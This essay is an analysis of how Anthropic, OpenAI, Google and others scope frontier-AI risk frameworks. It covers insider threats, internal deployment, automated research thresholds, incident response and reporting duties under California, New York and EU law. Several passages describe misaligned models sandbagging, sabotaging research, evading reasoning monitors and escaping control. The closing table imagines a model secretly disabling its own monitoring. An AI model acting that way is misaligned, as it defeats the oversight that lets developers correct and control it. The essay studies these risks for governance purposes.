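After adding a risk to its framework, a developer still has to choose which attackers its safeguards must stop. It bases that choice on a threat model, and a small change to that threat model can exclude a whole group of potential attackers.

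In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. It defines insiders as "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who have no such access and cannot request it, as well as criminal gangs and terrorist organisations that might try to steal the weights. Before the change, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

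Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people access to a model without safeguards, and it saw only a minor risk from the few employees who could steal the model.

The claim about likelihood is plausible, though Anthropic gives no figures. Anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, but few people have the access needed to steal a model's weights. The argument also holds for a thief who keeps the weights to himself, because he adds one dangerous user to a threat model concerned with thousands of them.

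It is much weaker for an insider who posts the weights online. That would create the situation Anthropic fears, in which large numbers of people can use the model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not reverse it. By contrast, Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it finds one, and its 2025 policy required it to do so promptly. In the same policy, Anthropic conceded that a model might never pass its misuse tests if the weights were public, because users could probably remove the safeguards with further training.

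Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose universal jailbreaks are ten times as common as insider leaks of model weights, and Anthropic closes each jailbreak after two weeks, but leaked weights remain useful for two years. For every leak, ten jailbreaks would give attackers 20 weeks of access in total, while the leaked weights would give them 104 weeks, or about five times as much.

Different numbers would give a different answer, since a jailbreak might circulate privately for months, and leaked weights are useful only to people who can find enough computing power or someone willing to host the model. Still, Anthropic's conclusion depends on both how likely each kind of access is and how long it lasts, and the company's published reasoning covers only likelihood.

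The small number of capable employees is not very reassuring either, because outsiders who want the weights know whom to approach. The standard would cover a terrorist group that hacked its way in, but apparently not one that bribed an engineer with access to the weights, or at least not the engineer's part.

Anthropic made the change in the same month that it activated ASL-3, which could suggest that it narrowed the standard to fit the security it already had. There is no conclusive evidence in the changelog either way. Judged on its reasoning alone, Anthropic was justified in working on jailbreaks first but not in saying that insiders made no significant difference.

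Threat models can also miss attackers nobody has thought of. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Anthropic at least put its exclusion in writing, so outsiders can dispute it.

### Severity floors

A severity floor is the smallest harm that a framework is designed to prevent. OpenAI's floor for economic damage is hundreds of billions of dollars, which is high even by the standards of disaster planning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an event is catastrophic under the UK's National Risk Register if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum itself refers to severe harm to many people or losses of tens of billions of dollars.

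OpenAI says it set a high threshold for including a category of risk so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This need not weaken protection against smaller biological attacks. The threshold determines which categories enter the framework, but a classifier that blocks help with a dangerous pathogen will block it whether the user hopes to kill twenty people or twenty thousand.

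The severity floor matters more for harms spread across many small cases. Fraud against individual pensioners could cost a great deal in total without any one case coming near the floor. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion might be existentially dangerous to particular people, such as children, even if it is not a catastrophe for society. OpenAI's usage rules may protect those people, but OpenAI won't set a capability threshold for such harms.

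### What counts as new

Whether a model creates a new risk depends on what other tools are available. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes static baselines, which are fixed at a particular date, from marginal baselines, which change as other tools improve. A static baseline can leave a careful company holding itself to a standard that its competitors ignore, while a marginal baseline can allow the "risk creep" described earlier, in which many small increases in risk add up.

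Suppose a rival has already released an open model that could help a would-be attacker troubleshoot failed cultures. OpenAI compares its own next model with the tools of 2021, so that model can still reach the High threshold despite the rival's release. Meta's approach, as the Forum describes it, counts other frontier models among the existing tools, so a second model with the same ability might add nothing new. Microsoft also measures uplift over currently available tools, including open-weight models.

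The moving baseline shows more accurately what one more release would change. But it favors the company that releases second and gives that company little reason to ask whether the first release was a mistake.

### When a competitor goes first

OpenAI and Anthropic have both judged a model's capabilities relative to a fixed date, then taken competitors into account when deciding how strongly to safeguard it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. As described in the previous section, OpenAI's framework also says the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them.

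That exception drew some of the strongest criticism of the 2025 update. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed. OpenAI says the exception's conditions, which include a public admission and a promise to stay more protective than the rival, are meant to avoid such a race.

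The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival is easy to meet when the rival has no safeguards. The condition that matters most is OpenAI's judgement that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even if several companies each made that judgement honestly about a small change of their own, the overall risk could still rise a good deal.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey, Google's framework said that adopting its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google could also lower the security level for a model that was not meaningfully different from widely available models, provided those had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". That condition is a weak test for biological weapons, because attacks would be rare and slow to prepare, so the absence of a known attack is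 little evidence that the available models are safe.

Anthropic's earlier policy had a clause much like OpenAI's, under which a competitor's carelessness could lower the developer's own standard. Anthropic's clause included a promise to keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer and to press for regulation. The current version adds a commitment that could raise Anthropic's standard. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor is using a significantly better protection, such as a better jailbreak defence, and could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a release.

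### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can make it without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the legal framework, and the company presents important ones to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

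At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's safety policy. Before a change takes effect, the board must approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must also explain in each risk report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. The Frontier Model Forum's survey also covers Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but it doesn't identify who sets the scope of those companies' frameworks.

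In every case described here, the company itself decides which risks count. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems came close to posing it. She also objected to the word "frontier", which companies had used to avoid publishing safety evaluations of powerful models. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A company can narrow its framework by calling fewer models "frontier", without changing its list of risks.

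Developers reply that they consult outside experts and publish their changes. The published records help, but they explain some changes better than others. OpenAI explained at some length why it moved nuclear weapons within its framework. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy had thresholds for all four CBRN threats and listed cyberattacks for further study. Version 3.4 of the policy has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and the list is gone. The changelog doesn't mention either removal, although its entry for the 2026 rewrite refers readers to a separate post.

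Anthropic accepts much of this objection. Its policy says that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Until third parties take on that role, developers can keep changing their own lists of which misuse to cover. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, and much of the document dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

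## Rules for capabilities that developers run themselves

Developers can decide whether their own models do research, write security code or work unsupervised on internal systems, but they can't decide whether an outsider wants to build a weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore have separate rules for some internal uses. These rules mainly address models that act against the company's intentions and AI research that speeds up sharply. They do much less to address employees who deliberately use an internal model to cause harm.

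### Four sources of harm in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has the most detailed rules of the three companies. The table sorts version 3.4 of its policy by who would cause the harm. "Plan" marks Anthropic's own plans, and "recommended" marks its recommendations for the industry.

| Source of harm | Who acts | What triggers concern | Argument for safety (recommended) | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
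| Outside misuser | A customer, or a thief who has the weights | The model crosses a threshold for chemical or biological weapons, or for automated research | Users and thieves will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Plan: classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, security |
| Malicious insider | An employee or contractor, up to and including the chief executive | The model crosses the threshold for automated research | Even insiders with the most access will not get significant help in causing a catastrophe | Plan: logs of critical AI development, which AI systems search. Recommended: an internal usage policy, compartments, monitoring |
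| Misaligned model | The model itself | The company relies heavily on the model and gives it wide access, and serious sabotage is plausible | The model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Plan: public reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring. Recommended: limits on access, code review, monitoring, tests for deception |
| Automated research | Models working for the developer | Models could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | The arguments about outsiders and insiders, plus a stricter one about the models' own goals | Plan: ambitious security research, full logging, alignment assessments, outside review. Recommended: security at roughly RAND level 4 |

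Anthropic has no separate threshold for malicious insiders and deals with them only in its recommendations for automated research. It recommends that developers make a safety argument about malicious customers once a model crosses the lower biological threshold, but recommends no such argument about malicious employees who use the model internally until the developer's models can automate research. Yet the model could help either group with biological cultures, and the internal version might refuse less often.

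Anthropic might not catch him under its own plan either. The logs will cover critical AI development, which may not include a few questions about a failed culture.

### When research counts as automated

Anthropic worries that very fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now it tests only models' ability to do AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits current models best. Faster AI research could also quickly lead to all the other dangers.

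A company's models can cross the threshold in two ways. One is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to be able to do all their work for $5 billion or less, and being able to do nine-tenths of it for almost nothing would not be enough.

The other way is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the speed of AI progress. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the change. Finally, the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

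"Double" here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so a developer working at double speed achieves an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain would mean progress only about 1.3 times as fast as before, because ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough either, since doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the resulting progress.

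In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed by half, because the trend might simply continue. That makes sense if the aim is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But a company in this position could depend on AI for most of its research, and a malicious insider there would have as much AI capability to misuse as one at a company that had crossed the threshold. The threshold for misaligned models might still apply to such a company, but Anthropic's recommendations on insiders would not.

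Anthropic has revised the test twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the company need only "observe or expect" the doubling, it could meet the threshold based on what it expects from future models. According to UA.News, Anthropic told investors that it may soon reach the threshold but had not found that any current model exceeds it. It also acknowledged that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might not notice a future one in time. This is a weakness because the recommended protections against insiders depend on someone noticing the acceleration.

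The three safety arguments that Anthropic recommends at this threshold cover outsiders, insiders and the models' own goals, but not whether the company should be doing research so fast. If the chief executive and the board decided to let AI systems design the next model at full speed, they would break no usage policy, so this would not be deliberate misuse, and it would not be an accident either. A developer could make all three arguments honestly and still upset the balance of power, a risk that is one of Anthropic's reasons for having the threshold.

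Anthropic told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. This position is sensible, but it is a forecast and does not forbid that use.

### Google's and OpenAI's thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Models that cost four times as much as the people they replaced could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's automation threshold.

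Google recommends RAND security level 3 for models that can accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that can automate it. Someone who stole a model that can automate research, and who had enough computing power, could soon use it to build even more dangerous ones. When models only accelerate research, Google expects much of the speedup to come from how it combines them with its own working methods, so stolen weights would be less useful.

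In April 2026 Google merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one category of risk. A model reaches the lowest threshold, which covers stealth, if it can learn enough about its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control. The research thresholds are higher because Google expects misalignment, misuse and wider disruption to become severe together. Grouping these risks is also practical because investigators might never establish whether a flaw in an AI-built system began with the model or with an employee.

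OpenAI treats the subject differently in its two documents. Its Preparedness Framework has a tracked category for AI self-improvement, but abilities such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and bypassing safety mechanisms are only research categories, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for loss of control. At tier 2, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

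These tiers combine skill and stealth, which Anthropic and Google mostly treat separately. A model that could do all of OpenAI's research but was bad at hiding things would not clearly fit tier 2 or tier 3. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

### Which internal models the rules reach

Anthropic's risk reports must cover every model it has released. They must also cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. An internal model does not qualify just because it can help with biological weapons, but if it qualifies for another reason, Anthropic must assess its weapons risks too.

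The same difference applies to what Anthropic must publish between reports. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis if the model goes beyond those it has already analysed for weapons, misalignment or automated research. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish and must do so only if the model goes beyond those already analysed for misalignment or automated research.

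These rules have already covered a model the public cannot use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that showed a "noticeable improvement" on many of Anthropic's own tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and other work, and the August 2026 risk report covered it. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant is more likely to come from internal use than from outside use. If so, the company is right to examine most closely what its models do internally.

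It is also reasonable to worry less about customers misusing a model they cannot access. This argument is weaker for theft, since a thief would want the best model whether or not Anthropic sells it, and it does not apply to employees, who can already use the model.

Google similarly requires safeguards against misuse only when it deploys a model externally. For misalignment and automated research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating research. Google says it monitors for insider misuse but thinks baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough for now. It recommends stronger measures to protect the weights, including dedicated insider-risk teams.

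OpenAI's legal framework covers models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight mechanisms. OpenAI doesn't say which cases. A model that hid its actions from a monitor would seem to be covered, but an employee who asked an internal model about cultures he was growing might not be. He would still face some obstacles, because the company screens staff and watches for unusual activity.

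OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when a model rated High in cybersecurity is used internally at large scale. For models rated High in biology or AI self-improvement, it requires only security controls inside the company, even though research is the work a misaligned model could corrupt most easily. For models at the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

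### Why internal use might need different rules

Misuse and loss of control have different causes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a model from weakening the next model's safety training. It could also prevent the developer's testers from finding out what the model knows.

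Internal use is also easier to measure. Developers have to test cautiously for misuse because outsiders may try much harder than the developers did to get dangerous work out of a model. Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence.

A developer has more control over its own use of its models than over its customers' use, and it can stop its own work quickly. Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

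This is a good argument for having different rules, but it assumes that the developer will use its control even when that slows its work or costs it money. Automated research could make the company faster than its rivals, and every restriction reduces that advantage. The people deciding whether to stop would also have the most to gain from continuing. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. Anthropic has told investors that AI could speed up model development so much that the company can't build and test safeguards in time.

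The argument also works better for models than for staff. A developer can monitor employees' use of its models more closely than customers' use, but it may be tempted not to because it trusts its employees. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic required intensive red-teaming of safeguards for general access but accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use.

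Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. During that period, a contractor who wanted to misuse the models would have faced fewer obstacles than a customer asking the same questions.

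The number of chats is evidence against the idea that companies will naturally control their own use more tightly, though it doesn't show that any contractor tried to build a weapon. Anthropic itself disclosed the problem in the August risk report, and The Next Web considers it the most serious item there. Most news coverage led with misalignment because Anthropic had raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low".

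Anthropic has considered at least one kind of malicious insider in more detail. The August report argues that there is a low risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, in which someone trains dangerous goals into a model.

### OpenAI's internal safeguards since 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the new framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on his newsletter AI Lab Watch. He thought the new framework was clearly better than the first version, which had dealt with alignment in one "extremely frustrating" sentence. It prominently addressed misalignment during internal deployment, but he still called it "totally inadequate", especially for that risk.

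One reason was that only a cybersecurity rating triggered the safeguards against misalignment, and he was moderately worried about where OpenAI had set that threshold. He also thought the possible safeguards were inadequate. Most importantly, OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so he didn't think the framework was much of a commitment.

OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. After one of its models was involved in a security breach in July 2026, the company began monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, as it reported in November. This monitoring no longer depends on a model's cybersecurity rating. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

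Stein-Perlman's objection about certainty is harder to answer. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". A safety case would make it much easier to see why the company thinks a model is safe, but somebody would still have to decide how strong the case must be.

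OpenAI announced these changes in posts while it was still preparing the new version of its framework described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Until the framework includes these changes, OpenAI can drop them without amending it.

### Who else can look inside

Few outsiders can observe internal use, so oversight depends mostly on the company's own reports. Anthropic must get outside review of them only under the narrow conditions described earlier, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report and should at least ask for one next time.

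METR (2026), an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, nonetheless reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the section, so it published two versions of its review and advised readers to rely on the version covering the report as METR first received it. Publishing both lets outsiders see how Anthropic's account changed.

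In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, whose first work will focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

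In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. All four claims Apollo will test concern the behaviour of models, so even a thorough assessment could miss an employee misusing a model.

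Law could make such checks compulsory. In an exchange that thezvi recounts, Nathan Calvin complained that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would go much further. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Regulators could block either step if they found the risk unacceptable, and the law would limit how far AI systems could be used to improve themselves.

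## Incident-response plans and what the law counts as an incident

Developers have published little about their incident-response plans, so the law is the clearest public guide to which events they must act on. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a developer has to report customers' misuse only after it has caused harm, and probably only after a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer can trigger the duty to report before anyone is hurt. The EU's rules also depend on harm, but they set no minimum number of victims.

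### Deployment corrections

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a developer should do about a dangerous model after release. They proposed "deployment corrections", restrictions a developer places on a model already in use. The proposal covers dangerous behaviour and use as well as "significant potential" for such incidents, so a developer following it would not wait for an attack to succeed.

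Tests before release miss some dangers, and a model can become more dangerous after release as users connect it to tools or learn to prompt it better. In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a company lets customers send its model more prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical. Opposition forces use these agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the company learns of this from journalists. It restores a limit for everyone except approved customers in critical work, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and tightening its controls before it lifts the limit again.

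O'Brien and colleagues recommend different tools for different threats, such as output filters against dangerous biological designs and limits on the number of requests against mass-produced misinformation. If the man with the grudge got past a filter, the company could close his account, but he might open another. It could stop its model from discussing the pathogen, but that would also cut off the vaccine laboratory. Restricting the topic to approved customers would let the laboratory keep working and keep the man out, unless he got into the laboratory's account.

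Completely withdrawing a model gets harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, too soon for many customers to have built on either. Withdrawing a widely used model could break customers' products and, in some industries, cause deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to give themselves a contractual right to restrict a model and to arrange fallbacks for critical customers.

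None of these tools works once a model's weights have been released openly or leaked, because people can run copies on their own computers. In the proposal's airborne-rabies example, the company that lost the weights plays no part in the response because it has nothing left to restrict. Firms that rent out computing power might refuse to run a dangerous copy, but only if they knew about it. The developer of an open model therefore has its last real chance to prevent misuse when it decides whether to release the weights.

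### OpenAI's plan, step by step

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework outlines its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The outline doesn't mention deliberate misuse by name, so the right-hand column of the table below is inference.

| Step | What OpenAI states | What it probably means for the man with the grudge |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A range of safety incidents, including those that the law makes reportable | The plan covers a mass-casualty attack; coverage of a failed attempt is uncertain |
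| Detection | Automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on or off the platform | Monitoring might flag his questions, or OpenAI might first hear of him from the news |
| Triage | Staff decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify | A question that the model refused may go no further than ordinary account enforcement |
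| Investigation | Response teams look for the root cause, scope and impact | They would ask how he got past the safeguards and whether others had done the same |
| Containment | The teams act to contain the incident "if necessary" | They could close his account or block the jailbreak |
| Follow-up | Longer-term fixes, and a retrospective "if needed" | OpenAI might retrain its classifiers |
| Reporting | Staff check the company's legal duties and whether other outreach is "advisable" | OpenAI could call the police even where no law required it |

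The outline contains no severity levels, no deadlines for containment, and no indication of who can order a model's withdrawal. OpenAI gave a few more details to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveyed developers' incident reporting in November 2025. The company said it could roll back a model worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use, and that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. It had used a rollback after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. The flattery was accidental, so the episode is good evidence that rollback works but not of how OpenAI would respond to an attacker.

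OpenAI has a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, which "may cover certain cybersecurity incidents that are reportable". Theft of model weights seems to fall under this plan. If the thief then used the weights to grow a pathogen, both plans would presumably apply. OpenAI hasn't explained which team would lead the response.

SB 53 gives the outline some legal force, since a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise to act "if necessary" is much harder to break than a promise to contain every biological incident within six hours. Developers also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since attackers could learn from a detailed account of how a company detects them. But the law lets developers redact material for public safety if they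 describe and justify the redaction, so they could publish most of a plan and withhold the sensitive parts.

### Anthropic and the other developers

In December 2025 Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and cyberattacks. The voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic said the compliance framework also covers how it responds to safety incidents, but its announcement did not describe the steps.

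Readers can only infer that the response procedure covers misuse as well as sabotage, though the inference is strong for the worst attacks. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include the harm from a biological attack that kills more than 50 people with a model's expert help. For smaller incidents, Anthropic's announcement gives no more guidance than OpenAI's outline.

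In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached one of its capability thresholds and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Because this aim depends on what a model can do, it could apply before any incident and might not apply after one. Google had also published a report on how scammers and state-aligned groups misused its Gemini models. Meta regularly published reports on abuse of its social platforms but none on abuse of its frontier models. xAI had stated a general aim of transparency but had not said whether it would publish reports on misuse.

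Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the fullest answer in the survey. It claimed that it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and that it had held a live emergency drill in the past year. It also claimed to have a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological ones. None of this information would help an attacker, so other developers could disclose as much.

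SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish something on incident response. The law counts a developer as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers can use METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) as a template. It is based on the EU's code of practice and includes a section on readiness for serious incidents.

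### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 starts from a definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
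- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
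- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The California Legislature clearly meant to cover misuse, since its findings refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and name biological attacks. The definition fits the man with the grudge better than honest mistakes. If the vaccine technician's live sample killed sixty people, the event would probably fall outside the law, because the model would have given bad advice but no help with a weapon. In the case of the laboratory whose model grew the dangerous strain, a single injury might count as an incident under the clause on loss of control. But SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and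 the model was pursuing the measure that the staff had chosen.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore isn't responsible under it for a model that repeats information from a textbook. But the developer can't excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's model provides the same information, as it could under the moving baselines that some safety frameworks use.

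Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer learns that the man has grown his pathogen with its model's help and plans to release it tomorrow. He has not yet harmed anyone, stolen any weights or lost control of the model. Read literally, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn anyone, which is a strange gap in a rule about imminent danger. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

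### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, which narrowed the class.

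The New York State Assembly's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word but sets tighter deadlines. Once a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, it has 72 hours to report it. The second trigger matters for biological misuse because investigators might need months to prove that an attacker used a particular model. California's deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, so a developer there could argue that it had not discovered the incident until that proof was complete.

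New York also keeps California's 24-hour rule, with the same gap. Penalties for repeat violations rise to $3 million.

### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable ones, to report to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 that expressly excludes the Article 55 duty, so developers of frontier models can use it only as an analogy.

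The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of several harms, whether directly or indirectly. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* lists these as death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, even if nobody made a weapon, so the technician's accident would fit this definition more easily than California's.

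Whether misuse fits the legal definition depends on how one reads "incident". The word appears alongside "malfunctioning", which suggests that an incident need not be a malfunction and could perhaps include a criminal's use of a model that works as designed. This broader reading seems better because the definition includes indirect causes, though a developer could reply that an incident "of an AI system" means that something went wrong with the system, not that someone used it to commit a crime. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's guidance considers when an incident directly or indirectly causes harm, but it concerns high-risk systems.

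The reporting deadlines for frontier developers come from the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer has two days if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents, which could help them find misuse that their own monitoring misses.

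### Five invented events

The table below applies California's and the EU's rules to five invented events. The results under New York's law should be the same as under California's, since the definitions match.

| Event | SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked request.** The man asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen, and the model refuses | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| **Jailbreak without harm.** He gets past the refusal and obtains expert help, then abandons his plan | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
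| **Small attack.** He uses the help to release the pathogen, killing two people and seriously injuring nine | Arguable, but probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| **Costly cyberattack.** A criminal uses a model to do $2 billion of damage, choosing the targets and approving each step | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| **Deception without harm.** A model secretly disables the monitoring of its own work, outside any test | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable |

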